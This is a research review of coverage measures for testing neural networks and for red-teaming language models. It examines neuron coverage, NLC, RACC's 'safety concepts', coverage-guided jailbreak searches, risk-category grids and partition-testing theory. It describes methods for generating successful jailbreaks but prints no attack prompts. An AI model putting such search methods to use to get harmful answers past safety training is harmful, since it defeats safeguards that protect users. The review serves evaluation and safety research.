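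Geometric diversity correlated consistently but not strongly with the number of faults. The correlations were between 0.25 and 0.39 for the digit and clothing networks and one of the object networks. At a correlation of 0.3, the more diverse of two equal-sized subsets contains more faults in roughly 60% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. A tester can compute diversity without running the network or having access to it. Diversity was also almost unrelated to coverage, with a significant positive correlation in 13 of 175 tests, so the coverage measures were not just worse ways of measuring diversity.

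The result may be circular, because geometric diversity and the fault groups both rely on VGG-16 features. Images that are spread out in those features will tend to fall into more groups, whatever the tested network has learned. To address a related problem, Aghababaeyan and colleagues clustered all the test images for two of the networks, including those classified correctly. Subsets that included images from more of these clusters did not contain more faults. This makes it less likely that variety among the images alone explains the result, but forming the groups without VGG-16 would be a better test.

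### A measure without a list of targets

NLC appeared after most of these negative results, and Yuan and colleagues reported that it outperformed the earlier measures. In one part of their evaluation, they used each measure to guide how they altered images. Kim and colleagues, who criticise most of the work, call this part properly designed and agree that NLC can be useful for generating tests. However, this part only supports using coverage to guide the next test and does not show that coverage predicts errors.

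The other part tested whether NLC ranks suites by quality. Yuan and colleagues built suites whose order they considered obvious. For example, they expected 10,000 real images to score higher than 10,000 noisy copies of 100 images, and successful adversarial images to score higher than the real ones. They also altered 1,000 images with adversarial methods without changing the network's answers, and expected these to score lower than the 10,000 originals. Only NLC ranked that last pair as expected.

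Kim and colleagues dispute that these orders are obvious. A suite of only adversarial images may reveal many errors while leaving most normal situations untested, so a measure of thoroughness need not rank it first. Altered images that the network still classifies correctly may be valuable too, because they lie close to the point where its answer changes. To test this, they planted 101 artificial faults in networks for a ten-category dataset. The original images detected 44 of the faults and the altered images detected 46. This is a modest counterexample, because the difference is tiny and they seem to have altered the whole test set rather than a sample of 1,000. A simpler objection is that the original set was ten times as large as that sample, so counting the images would also have produced the expected order.

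Their criticism of the formula is stronger. Suppose two inputs cause outputs of +10 and −10 in a neuron, which gives a variance of 100. Adding two inputs with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, although the larger suite has lost nothing. Yuan and colleagues had noticed the problem and updated the score only when a new input raised it. With that rule, the result depends on the order of the tests:

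```
+10 and −10 first:  score 100; +5 and −5 do not raise it     → final score 100
+5 and −5 first:    score 25; +10 and −10 raise it to 62.5   → final score 62.5
```

Kim and colleagues measured this effect by shuffling real test sets 20 times. The lowest score was up to 4.2% below the highest on the smaller of two datasets, and between 7.5% and 10.4% below it on ImageNet. Differences of this size could reverse the ranking of two similar suites. They also found that the last layer contributed more than 89% of the total score, so the total barely reflects the other layers. NLC also has no maximum, so a tester cannot use it to work out what share of the testing is done.

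Kim and colleagues did not correlate NLC with error counts over many suites of equal size, so none of this proves that NLC fails to predict errors. Two of them, Jinhan Kim and Shin Yoo, had also created a rival measure, surprise coverage. But their calculations are easy to check, and the evidence that NLC predicts errors rested largely on the disputed rankings.

Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2023), also cited in the review, found that input distribution coverage correlated strongly with fault detection. This measure uses a second network to compress each input into a few features, then counts the combinations of features that the tests include. Like geometric diversity, it is based on the inputs rather than the neurons of the tested network. However, Aghababaeyan and colleagues cite work by Byun and colleagues in which a similar measure was only about as good at revealing errors as the measures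 based on neurons.

### Why a neuron is not like a line of code

A test must run a faulty line of code to expose the fault, but neuron coverage has no such logical connection to errors. Every neuron computes an output for every input, and the tester sets the threshold above which it counts as active. A neuron that outputs zero is the closest parallel to a line that does not run, since it has no influence on later layers, as Pei and colleagues note. Yet an inactive neuron can cause an error. A network may misclassify a car because the neuron that should respond to wheels stays inactive, and the failing image then covers fewer neurons than a correctly classified one.

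Errors can also depend on combinations of neurons. Pei and colleagues motivate their measure with a network that distinguishes faces from cars and mistakes a clown for a car, because a red nose activates the neurons for "nose" and "red" together. Random tests will rarely include a clown, and covering both neurons doesn't require one, since a suite with one ordinary face and one red car activates each neuron without testing the combination. A later measure, neuron path coverage, is meant to trace how a network reaches a decision, by analogy with the paths through a program.

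A few starting inputs can be enough to reach full neuron coverage. DeepXplore reached 100% from 6 to 35 of them, although for the image and driving networks this excluded the fully connected layers, where some neurons are hard to activate. Once a small suite reaches 100%, the measure cannot distinguish it from one a thousand times larger. A higher activation threshold avoids this problem. At 0.75, even the full set of 10,000 digit images covered only 58% to 84% of the neurons in three networks. But the network gives no basis for choosing a threshold that separates a thorough suite from a poor one.

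Coverage works best if inputs that reach the same target tend to succeed or fail together. But a network can give different answers to two images that look identical to a person and cause similar activations. Aghababaeyan and colleagues cite an argument by Li and colleagues that adversarial images are scattered across all the regions that the coverage measures define, while ordinary errors are spread thinly among them. If so, reaching a region is little evidence that the suite has found the errors in it, which is an extreme case of low coupling.

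Finally, unnatural inputs can raise coverage without exposing any fault. Chen, Yan and colleagues observed that one fast, crude attack raised boundary coverage more easily than subtler attacks did, probably because its images were less realistic. A picture of random noise may also push many neurons outside the range they showed in training, but it has no correct label, so none of the network's answers can count as an error.

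## Does coverage of a language model's internal states track successful attacks?

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state. Researchers have tried to use this internal activity as a coverage target for red-teaming, as they had used the neurons of image classifiers. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a harmful answer past the model's safety training. Researchers want a measure that rises when a suite gains a new jailbreak but barely moves when it gains a rewording of an old prompt.

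### Attack prompts look different from inside

*Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024) was the first study of this kind. It used four open models, ranging from OPT-125M (125 million parameters) to Gemma-2-27B (27 billion). The researchers started with 1,500 everyday questions and added 500 prompts of a single kind to make each larger suite: paraphrases of the questions, plain harmful requests, or attack prompts, which wrap a harmful request in text meant to prevent a refusal. In other suites, they replaced 500 of the everyday questions with these prompts, keeping the total at 1,500.

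They left out every measure that needs each neuron's range over the training data. Storing the hidden states for just 8,000 prompts took 5.2 terabytes. Of the five measures they kept, neuron coverage, top-k coverage and NLC work as they do in image classifiers. Top-k patterns counts the different combinations of most active neurons, and TensorFuzz coverage counts clusters of similar layer outputs. The table gives the change in the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens. Each figure is an average over the four models.

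| Measure | 500 paraphrases added | 500 plain harmful requests added | 500 attack prompts added | 500 attack prompts swapped in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | +3.2% | +6.2% | +15.2% | +10.7% |
| Top-k coverage | +7.5% | +11.3% | +17.4% | +5.6% |
| Top-k patterns | +33.0% | +24.6% | +33.0% | −0.3% |
| TensorFuzz coverage | +24.1% | +23.3% | +45.9% | +15.9% |
| NLC | +2.8% | +1.7% | +44.0% | +41.0% |

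Top-k patterns is useless here because nearly every prompt forms a new pattern, whatever it contains. NLC's large average increase depends heavily on the smallest model, where attack prompts raised it by 109%, compared with 5% in Llama-2. Zhou and colleagues preferred neuron coverage and top-k coverage, which behaved similarly in all four models.

Neuron coverage clearly differs when a suite contains attack prompts, even between suites of equal size, but this doesn't show that coverage tracks successful attacks. Attack prompts often have an unusual format, which could explain the difference, and no suite contained harmless requests in the same format for comparison. All four models also received the same suites, so prompts were labeled as attacks based on how they were written, not on whether they worked on a given model.

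Attack prompts also raised coverage in OPT and Pythia, which have no safety training to get around. This suggests that the prompts' format matters a lot. Of the four models, coverage rose most in Pythia, by 24%, compared with 19% in Llama-2 and 10% in Gemma-2. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the unusual templates and instructions in attack prompts may be why they add more coverage than plain harmful requests in OPT and Pythia.

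The choice of layer also matters. In the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, swapping in attack prompts lowered neuron coverage by an average of 0.5%. The difference between attacks and paraphrases was greatest at the last token of the prompt and shrank in the larger models as they wrote their answers. Coverage could still be linked to attack success, because a model's state before it answers may already reflect whether it will refuse. But a measure of harmful behaviour would ideally show a larger difference as the model writes the harmful answer.

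In the same study, a small classifier was trained to recognise attack prompts from the number of active neurons in each block of layers. Its accuracy averaged 93.6% over three models, and it recognised several kinds of attack that were not in its training data. Internal activity therefore contains a lot of information about the type of prompt a model is processing. But the classifier labels single prompts, so its accuracy doesn't show whether a suite with higher coverage finds more failures.

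### Errors compared with harmless typos

An attack prompt is both new text and a possible failure, so an experiment has to separate the effects of the two. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) did this for ordinary errors. The study used six models with up to 7 billion parameters, including BERT, T5 and LLaMA, on four classification tasks, a translation task and a summarisation task. Its seven coverage measures included neuron coverage, k-multisection coverage, the two boundary measures and NLC. The newest measure, causality-aware coverage, counts the cause-and-effect links between neurons that the tests reveal.

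For the classification tasks, they started with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and made two copies of each, both with small changes to letters or words. The model's answer stayed the same for the noisy copy and became wrong for the adversarial copy. In one example, a typo in "How" left the answer unchanged, while a typo in "medicine" reversed it. If coverage tracks errors, the adversarial copies should increase coverage clearly more than the noisy ones do.

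Adversarial copies increased coverage only slightly more than noisy copies did. Ren and colleagues put the difference at 0.32% in their main finding and at 0.28% per case elsewhere in the same results. In their table, the average increase is 4.8 percentage points for adversarial copies and 4.6 for noisy copies, a difference of about 0.2 points. Whichever figure is right, harmless typos increase coverage about 95% as much as inputs that cause errors.

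The small difference is probably real, since it was statistically significant for most measures outside the NLC family. It was also larger in some settings, such as in decoder-only models, the type behind most chatbots, where neuron coverage with a threshold of 0.75 rose by 4.1 points with adversarial copies and 1.9 with noisy ones. But an adversarial attack keeps changing a text until the answer flips, so the adversarial copies may contain more changes than the noisy ones. Ren and colleagues also averaged each neuron's activity over all tokens, which could hide a brief burst that accompanies an error.

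These errors are wrong labels and bad translations, not harmful answers. A jailbreak changes the meaning and structure of a prompt far more than a typo does, and the authors leave such deliberate manipulations to future work. The experiment still shows why a jailbreak study needs a control group of equally unusual prompts that fail to jailbreak the model.

### Varied suites and repetitive ones

The same measures tracked the variety of texts much better. Ren and colleagues compared the 5,000 original texts with 5,000 slightly altered copies of a small sample, and with a larger set of such copies. They expected coverage to be highest for the originals, lower for the larger set of copies and lowest for the smaller one. This held in 26 of 33 combinations of measure, setting and model for classification, and in 18 of 22 for translation and summarisation. Three of the seven exceptions in classification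 came from neuron coverage with low thresholds, where coverage was almost complete to begin with. Another three came from NLC and its variant, and one from k-multisection coverage.

They also varied the balance of categories. One set had 2,500 texts from a single category, another had 5,000 from that category, and a third had 2,500 from each of two categories. Coverage increased in that order in 30 of 33 cases. The last two sets are the same size, so the difference between them can't come from the number of texts.

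*LeCov* (Xie, Song and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern with measures designed for language models. Four of its nine measures summarise the attention layers' output by its mean, variance and shape. Three count highly active neurons, either at one moment or repeatedly during an answer, and two use the model's uncertainty about the next token. The team generated suites of 1,000 prompts from questions in one, two, three or all categories of a truthfulness benchmark. In Llama-2-7B, coverage of the likelihood range rose from 32% with one category to 57% with all categories, and top-k neuron coverage rose from 19% to 32%.

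Both experiments used extreme contrasts. A tester can usually see that a suite consists of copies of a small sample, or that it leaves out most categories, without looking inside the model. A more useful experiment would test whether coverage can rank two reasonably varied suites, and whether the higher-ranked suite finds more failures. Neither team counted how many failures its varied and repetitive suites found.

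### Using coverage to choose the next prompt

Zhou and colleagues also used coverage to guide a search for new jailbreaks in Llama-2-7B. They started with five jailbreak prompts and had GPT-4 write ten new versions of each in every round. The guided search continued from the version that added the most coverage, while the comparison search continued from a random one. After five rounds and 250 prompts each, the guided search had produced 32 successful jailbreaks and the random search had produced 12.

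Four of the guided search's 20 extra successes came in the first round, which it led by six to two. As the team describes the procedure, coverage could not have influenced that round, because both searches were still rewriting the original prompts. In the remaining rounds the guided search led by 26 to 10. That lead would be unlikely to arise by chance if the prompts were independent, but they all descend from five originals, and one lucky rewrite can produce many similar successes. The team calls the experiment preliminary. It used one model, and the count doesn't show how many different weaknesses the guided search's 32 successful prompts exposed.

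Ren and colleagues ran a larger test with 1,000 starting texts and 10,000 altered ones. The guided search kept altering any text that raised coverage without causing an error.

| Guidance | Errors found in 10,000 texts | Gain over random changes, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None (random changes) | 1,589 | – |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 | 0.15 |
| Boundary coverage | 1,815 | 2.26 |
| Strong activation coverage | 1,801 | 2.12 |
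| All three combined | 2,045 | 4.56 |

The gain is reported as 4.56% in the abstract but 3.35% in the introduction. The first figure is the difference in percentage points between 20.45% for the combined search and 15.89% for random changes, which means the combined search found 29% more errors. The 3.35% matches nothing in the results and may be left over from an earlier draft. The gain from neuron coverage alone is only 15 errors, well within what chance would produce.

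Coverage may not have caused the larger gains. The random baseline appears to alter only the starting texts, while the guided search puts altered texts back in the queue and alters them again. Texts altered several times are further from the original and more likely to cause an error, whatever the reason for keeping them. The combined search keeps a text if any of the three measures rises, so it should keep more texts than the other searches, which could explain why it found the most errors.

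A baseline that keeps altered texts at random would isolate the effect of coverage better than one that only changes the starting texts. Xie and colleagues included this baseline when they tested coverage-guided searches for untruthful and toxic answers, and they report a higher success rate for their method than for several earlier techniques.

Computing coverage also takes time. The combined search by Ren and colleagues took about 265 seconds for classification and about 7,700 for translation and summarisation. They don't report how long the random search took, so their results don't show whether it would have caught up if it had run for as long.

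### Turning hidden states into "safety concepts"

Most neurons in a language model have little to do with safety, so counting all of them may bury the relevant activity. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, tried to remove the irrelevant part first. Their method has four steps:

1. They choose 100 harmful prompts, balanced across risk categories, as a calibration set.
2. They run these prompts through the model and record the hidden states in four middle layers.
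3. In each layer, they subtract the average hidden state and apply principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the prompts differ most. They keep 64 directions and call them safety concepts.
4. They measure how far each prompt in a test suite lies along each direction, and compute six coverage scores from the results.

If h(x) is the hidden state for prompt x, μ is the average over the calibration prompts and v_j is direction j, the activation of concept j is:

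```
f_j(x) = v_j · (h(x) − μ)
```

Two of the six scores, with the default thresholds and T for the test suite, are:

```
feature coverage  = |{ j : f_j(x) > 5 for at least one x in T }| / 64

pairwise coverage = |{ (i, j) : f_i(x) > 2.5 and f_j(x) > 2.5
                       for the same x in T }| / 2,016
```

Sixty-four concepts can form 2,016 pairs. Another score counts the concepts that are among the two strongest for at least one prompt. A fourth divides each concept's range into ten sections and counts the sections the suite reaches, as k-multisection coverage does for neurons. The last two scores sort the calibration prompts into 32 clusters. One counts the clusters the suite reaches, and the other counts the clusters that contain a test prompt far from the centre. Wei and colleagues average the scores over the four layers.

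Suppose there were only four concepts, and three prompts activated them like this:

| | Concept 1 | Concept 2 | Concept 3 | Concept 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 7 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| Prompt B | 1 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Prompt C | 3 | 1 | 4 | −8 |

Prompt A covers concept 1 and prompt B covers concept 2, so feature coverage is 50% with or without prompt C. For pairwise coverage, A covers the pair of concepts 1 and 2, B covers 2 and 3, and C covers 1 and 3. Together they cover three of six pairs, or 50%, compared with 33% without prompt C. Pairwise coverage can therefore increase when a prompt activates a new combination of concepts that the suite has already activated separately.

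The value of −8 shows a weakness in the formulas. Principal component analysis finds a line, but which end is positive is arbitrary. If the software had returned concept 4 with the opposite sign, prompt C would have scored +8, feature coverage would have been 75%, and pairwise coverage would have been 83%. Using the absolute value would fix this.

The term "safety concept" is also too strong for what the method finds. All the calibration prompts are harmful, so the directions show how harmful prompts differ from one another. They don't necessarily separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, or prompts the model refuses from prompts it answers. Wei and colleagues examined five of the ten strongest directions in one model and found that they corresponded to topics such as deception, harassment and violence. There were only 100 calibration prompts, so many of the weaker directions probably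 reflect quirks of individual prompts.

In the same model, the prompt that added the most pairwise coverage was a harmless question about how the model protects user data from hackers. It activated 24 concepts at once, which covered 276 pairs. A prompt can therefore score high by touching on many harmful topics without asking for anything harmful.

### Do successful jailbreaks add more coverage?

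Wei and colleagues tested the method on three models with about 7 billion parameters: Vicuna, Llama-2 and Qwen-2.5. They took harmful prompts from two benchmarks, SorryBench (44 risk categories) and ORBench (ten). They started with a base suite of harmful prompts and added an equal number of prompts of various kinds. The table shows the average change in the six RACC scores and in the five neuron-level measures from the 2024 study.

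| Prompts added | RACC, SorryBench | Neuron-level, SorryBench | RACC, ORBench | Neuron-level, ORBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More harmful prompts | +5.8% | +8.8% | +11.0% | +7.9% |
| Rewordings of old prompts | +1.7% | +7.8% | +6.7% | +21.7% |
| Benign prompts | +0.8% | +21.6% | +2.7% | +43.3% |
| Successful jailbreaks | +7.7% | +9.6% | +17.9% | +12.9% |

The clearest result is that benign prompts raised the neuron-level measures more than anything else did but hardly affected RACC. When benign prompts replaced harmful ones, RACC fell by 4.9% and 9.6%, while the neuron-level average rose by 16.8% and 30.4%. A team that chose prompts by these neuron-level measures could end up filling its suite with harmless questions.

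However, the neuron-level average of 43.3% combines very different measures. Benign prompts changed plain neuron coverage by less than 1%, because it was already at 99% or more in the base suites. Most of the average comes from top-k coverage and top-k patterns, which started low and rose by more than 80%. Red teams also seldom need help removing benign prompts, since they usually know what each prompt is meant to elicit.

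A more relevant comparison for predicting failures is between successful jailbreaks and an equal number of other harmful prompts. The jailbreaks added 1.9 points more to RACC on SorryBench and 6.9 points more on ORBench. The researchers built the jailbreak suites from prompts they already knew had succeeded, so the comparison can show that successful prompts differ on average from a general sample of harmful ones. But an evaluator comparing two new suites doesn't know which prompts in either will succeed, and the suites may differ by only a few successes.

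Even the average difference is unstable. The paper reports four runs for Vicuna on SorryBench with the default settings, one in the main comparison and three in checks of other design choices.

| Run | More harmful prompts | Successful jailbreaks | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | +7.6% | +7.6% | 0.0 |
| Check of calibration set size | +5.8% | +10.2% | +4.4 |
| Check of number of directions | +7.7% | +7.9% | +0.3 |
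| Check of thresholds | +7.5% | +4.5% | −3.0 |

(The last row averages the six scores at their default thresholds.) In the threshold check, the jailbreaks added less coverage than other harmful prompts on five of the six default scores for SorryBench and five of the six for ORBench. Wei and colleagues write that the jailbreak suite consistently gained more on the three scores for individual concepts, but their tables contradict this.

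The results are stronger for Llama-2 and Qwen on ORBench, where successful jailbreaks added 7.7 and 9.5 points more to coverage than other harmful prompts did. These jailbreaks may well occupy somewhat different regions of the models' hidden states. But the difference in one model ranged from −3.0 to +4.4 points across runs, so a single comparison between two suites can't reliably show which contains more successes.

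### Variety of harm, as defined by the calibration set

RACC tracked the variety of harmful topics more reliably than it tracked successful attacks. Wei and colleagues built suites of 100 ORBench prompts from two, five or ten risk categories. The average RACC score was 21% higher with five categories than with two, and 52% higher with ten. The average neuron-level score was 4% lower with five categories than with two, and 1% higher with ten. Because all the suites were the same size, this is good evidence that RACC measures variety. A tester who has the category labels could count the categories instead.

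Hidden states would be more useful if they revealed variety that the labels miss. The Vicuna results hint at this, since the strongest direction grouped prompts about deception that had two different labels in the benchmark. The researchers didn't test whether such groups correspond to separate weaknesses in the model.

Wei and colleagues also tested how much the score depends on the calibration prompts. They calibrated RACC on two categories at a time and scored suites of 100 prompts, each suite drawn from two categories. Scores were 10% lower when one of the suite's categories was missing from the calibration set than when both were included, and 25% lower when both were missing. The researchers count this in the method's favour because it shows that RACC measures the concepts they chose. It is also a risk for red-teaming, because a suite that explores a kind of harm nobody thought to include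 in the calibration set may score low for that reason.

### Finding successes early in a pool

The most practical test of RACC concerns the order in which a red team tries its prompts. A model processes a prompt much faster than it generates a full answer, so coverage could help a red team decide which answers are worth generating and judging. Wei and colleagues took a pool of SorryBench attack attempts, 70% of which had failed, and divided it into batches, each containing one risk category. They then ranked the batches by how much coverage they added.

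By the halfway point, the RACC scores for combinations of concepts had found 115.3 successful attacks on average across the three scores and three models, compared with 88.7 for the neuron-level scores. RACC had also reached about 37 or 38 risk categories, compared with 33.

The paper doesn't report a random order, which is the obvious baseline. It does report the area under the curve of successes found, scaled so that a random order would score 0.5 on average. RACC scored 0.680 and the neuron-level measures 0.561. A random order would also find half of all successes by the halfway point, but the paper doesn't give the total. A rough estimate is possible by treating each curve as two straight lines that meet in the middle. If c is the share of successes found by then:

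```
area = 0.25 + c / 2
```

For RACC, c is 0.86, which implies 134 successes in total. For the neuron-level measures, c is 0.62, which implies 143. A random order would therefore have found about 70 successes by the halfway point. By this estimate, RACC found around 65% more than chance and the neuron-level measures around 25% more.

This is the best evidence that RACC helps find attacks that work, but it doesn't show that a finished suite's RACC score predicts how many failures the suite finds. Each successful attack is counted separately, even if several exploit the same weakness. Models also fail more easily in some risk categories than in others. Since each batch came from one category, part of RACC's advantage may come from trying weak categories early, and success rates from earlier tests could also identify those categories.

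Comparison with a random baseline matters more in a second ordering task, where half of the pool consisted of valid prompts and the other half of rewordings and benign prompts. After half of the SorryBench batches, the share of valid prompts was 74.7% with the best RACC average and 25.3% with the neuron-level one. A random order would give about 50%, so the neuron-level measures did much worse than chance. Because half of the pool was valid, the second half of the neuron-level ranking must have been 74.7% valid, and reversing the ranking would have matched RACC exactly. On ORBench, the reversed ranking would have reached 62.4%, compared with 67.1% for RACC.

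### No one has correlated coverage with distinct failures

None of these researchers drew many red-teaming suites that took equal resources, counted the distinct failures each one found and correlated that count with coverage of internal states. Zhou and colleagues compared suites by the type of prompt they contained. Ren and colleagues compared suites in which every added text caused an error with suites in which none did. Wei and colleagues varied the number of risk categories at a fixed size, but didn't report how many successful attacks those suites contained. With little extra work, they could have drawn hundreds of suites of 100 prompts from their pool of attempts with known outcomes and categories.

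Related work doesn't answer this question. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, concludes that coverage measures often correlate weakly with error detection. It considers them less effective than choosing inputs that a model is uncertain about or that cause surprising activity. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) examines how well selection methods find failing tests for language models that analyse code, and how well they estimate accuracy on a small budget. But it covers only classification and deliberately excludes text generation.

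Features from a sparse autoencoder may be better coverage targets than neurons, since they are often easier to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a hidden state down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. *Less is Enough* (2026) defines coverage as the task-relevant features that a set of texts activates, and uses it to generate varied data. It proves that this measure captures feature coverage exactly, whereas grouping similar hidden states into clusters only approximates it. The proof follows from defining coverage in terms of those features, and doesn't show that a suite that activates more of them finds more failures.

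All these methods need access to a model's hidden states, which outside evaluators usually don't have for commercial models. Wei and colleagues tested only open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and leave open whether their results hold for much larger ones. In the 13-billion-parameter version of Vicuna, successful jailbreaks added more to RACC than other harmful prompts did, by 2.6 points on SorryBench but only 0.1 points on ORBench.

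## Does covering more risk categories and attack styles find more failures?

Coverage of hidden states mostly tracked how varied a suite's topics were. Anyone with the prompts can measure that variety without access to the model, by sorting the prompts into categories, placing them in a grid or calculating how much their texts differ.

### Measuring breadth from the prompts

The simplest measure of coverage is the share of listed risks that a suite tests. *ASTRAL* (Ugarte, Valle and colleagues, 2025) extends this to combinations by crossing 14 safety categories, such as animal abuse and privacy violation, with six writing styles and five persuasion techniques. A language model writes three prompts for each of the 420 combinations, so the suite of 1,260 prompts covers them all by design. *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* (2025) uses the same criterion to compare the safety of two reasoning models.

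A covered category can still contain large gaps. Ugarte and colleagues note that only one of the 839 drug-related entries in an older safety dataset mentions fentanyl, which they describe as the leading cause of drug deaths.

Other tools fill a grid as they search. Most of them, including Samvelyan and colleagues' method, build on MAP-Elites, a quality-diversity search algorithm that keeps the best prompt found so far for each cell. This approach is appealing because a search for harmfulness alone can keep selecting one family of attacks, as *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) notes. An attack that works in one cell can also be a starting point for an attack in another. When Samvelyan and colleagues wrote prompts from scratch, or rewrote them only within their own cell, fewer attacks succeeded.

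*Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026) crosses six attack strategies with six text encodings and six ranges of prompt length, which gives a grid of 216 cells. Its search filled 36 of them, a coverage of 16.7%.

A filled cell means different things in different tools. In that study, a prompt that the model refused could fill a cell. *RainbowPlus* stores only prompts that its judge estimates are at least 60% likely to have drawn an unsafe answer, so a filled cell counts as a failure. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (Shihab and Afrin, 2026) uses "visitation coverage" for cells where the search has tried something and "exploit coverage" for cells where it has found a failure.

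The third approach needs no list. An embedding model turns each prompt into a list of numbers, so that prompts with similar meanings lie close together. The spread of a suite of n prompts can then be the average distance between two of them:

```
spread = 2 / (n(n − 1)) · Σ distance(prompt i, prompt j)   over all pairs
```

*Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that uses embedding distance to steer a search. The tool keeps an archive of failing prompts and rewards a new prompt for its distance from the nearest one in the archive.

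A suite can have a high average distance between prompts even if it contains few distinct ones. Two prompts at a distance of 1, each copied 50 times, give an average of 0.505, slightly more than 100 different prompts that all lie 0.5 apart. Spreading tests out can also favour unusual ones. Chen, Kuo and Liu report in *Distributing Test Cases More Evenly in Adaptive Random Testing* that some methods for spreading out software tests choose too many from the edge of the input space. In an embedding space, the prompts at the edge may be ones that nobody would write. Still, for image classifiers, a related measure of variety did predict how many groups of errors a test set contained.

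### Ten tests and two categories

Software engineers worked out the theory of testing by category decades ago, under the name of partition testing. A tester divides all possible inputs into classes and draws some tests from each. Random testing ignores the classes. Let q be the failure rate over all inputs, q_i the failure rate in class i, n the number of tests and n_i the number drawn from class i. The chance of finding at least one failure is:

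```
random:    1 − (1 − q)^n
by class:  1 − (1 − q_1)^n_1 · (1 − q_2)^n_2 · … · (1 − q_k)^n_k
```

Suppose one category holds 90% of inputs and another holds 10%. The model fails on 10% of inputs in the large category and never in the small one, so q is 0.09. With ten tests:

```
random:                          1 − 0.91^10     = 0.61
five tests in each category:     1 − 0.9^5 · 1^5 = 0.41
nine in the large, one in the small: 1 − 0.9^9 · 1   = 0.61
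```

The equal split wastes five tests on a category without failures. If the failures are in the small category instead, again at a rate of 10%, the equal split should find more of them.

| Ten tests | Failures in the large category | Failures in the small category | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Five in each | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Nine and one | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.36 |

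Covering categories evenly therefore helps when failures are concentrated in small categories and hurts when they are concentrated in large ones. The equal split does best in the last column, where the tester considers both cases equally likely. A red team that doesn't know where a model is weak therefore has some reason to spread its prompts evenly. Weyuker and Jeng (1991), in *Analyzing partition testing strategies*, showed that testing by class can be better or worse than random testing, and that the two are equally good if every class has the same failure rate.

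Chen and Yu (1994) proved that a proportional split, like the nine and one above, never does worse than random testing. If class i holds a share p_i of the inputs and gets n · p_i tests, the chance of missing every failure is:

```
Π (1 − q_i)^(n · p_i)  ≤  ( Σ p_i · (1 − q_i) )^n  =  (1 − q)^n
```

The inequality holds because a weighted geometric mean is never larger than the weighted arithmetic mean of the same numbers. But the guaranteed gain can be small. In the example, the proportional split raises the chance of finding a failure from 0.611 to 0.613. The guarantee also requires exact proportions, so a suite needs 1,000 tests to include one from a category with 0.1% of inputs.

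Early experiments found equally small differences. According to *STADS* (2018), Duran and Ntafos observed that drawing at least one test from every class worked only slightly better than random testing. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, varied the assumptions and again found little advantage. (A dissenting paper, *A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies* (1998), argues that some of the negative conclusions in this literature are wrong.)

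Hamlet and Taylor found that classes are more valuable when testers define them narrowly around failures they expect. *PSALM* (2025) describes the ideal as a homogeneous class, in which either every input fails or none does. If a class contains 10% of the inputs and all of them fail, ten random tests will miss the class 35% of the time, while a single test from it is certain to find a failure. Risk categories such as "fraud" are far from homogeneous, since a model may refuse most requests about fraud and answer a few. A narrower class, such as requests that use one jailbreak template, is closer to homogeneous.

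The theory also assumes there is a distribution of inputs to draw from at random. For ordinary software, this can be the way people use the program. In *Evaluating testing methods by delivered reliability*, Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998) judge a testing method by how reliable the program is in use after the faults the method found are fixed, so a failure that users seldom meet counts for little. Red teams can't rely on usage in this way, because an attacker will look for the rare prompt that works.

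### Same coverage, different numbers of failures

Ugarte and colleagues compared their suites with 1,260 prompts from an existing dataset, 90 for each of the 14 categories. They tested three versions of their tool on seven models. On five of the models, at least two versions found more than twice as many failures as the existing prompts. On the other two, the best version found 22% and 31% more.

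The suites were the same size and covered the risk categories equally. They differed in their coverage of styles and persuasion techniques, and in who wrote them. The tool's language model had 20 example prompts per category that had already drawn unsafe answers from GPT-3.5, and these examples could explain much of the advantage.

A comparison among the three versions is more informative. All three wrote three prompts for each of the same 420 combinations, so their size and nominal coverage were identical. Adding examples of the styles and persuasion techniques raised the number of failures in Mistral from 267 to 368. Letting the tool also search recent news raised the number in Llama 2 from 21 to 54. The coverage figure would have told an evaluator nothing about these differences. (Without examples, the tool may have imitated some styles badly, so the prompts may have covered fewer combinations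 than their labels suggest.)

*RainbowPlus* reports a similar result. For a fair comparison with Rainbow Teaming, one variant kept a single prompt per cell of the same grid. On one dataset, 95.6% of this variant's prompts succeeded against Ministral-8B, compared with 54.4% of Rainbow Teaming's. The two methods' prompts were about equally varied in wording. But RainbowPlus generates 20 candidates per round and discards those with low scores, so the two methods did not put equal effort into each prompt they kept, and selection partly explains RainbowPlus's high success rate.

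### Equal budgets, different breadth

*Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) gave several attack methods 15,000 queries each and recorded their breadth and failures. The methods included PAIR, which has a language model refine an attack repeatedly, and TAP, which explores a tree of such refinements. The study sorted prompts into a grid of 625 cells by how indirect the request is and how much authority the prompt claims. A cell counts as failing if a prompt in it scores above 0.5 for harm.

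| Method | Llama-3-8B, cells filled | Llama-3-8B, failing cells | GPT-OSS-20B, cells filled | GPT-OSS-20B, failing cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 5.3% | 30 | 0.8% | 3 |
| TAP | 41.8% | 255 | 25.6% | 68 |
| PAIR | 61.4% | 291 | 63.2% | 73 |
| MAP-Elites | 63.0% | 370 | 36.3% | 146 |

(I have left out a fifth method, GCG, because its figures for Llama-3-8B are impossible: 173 failing cells among 45 filled ones.)

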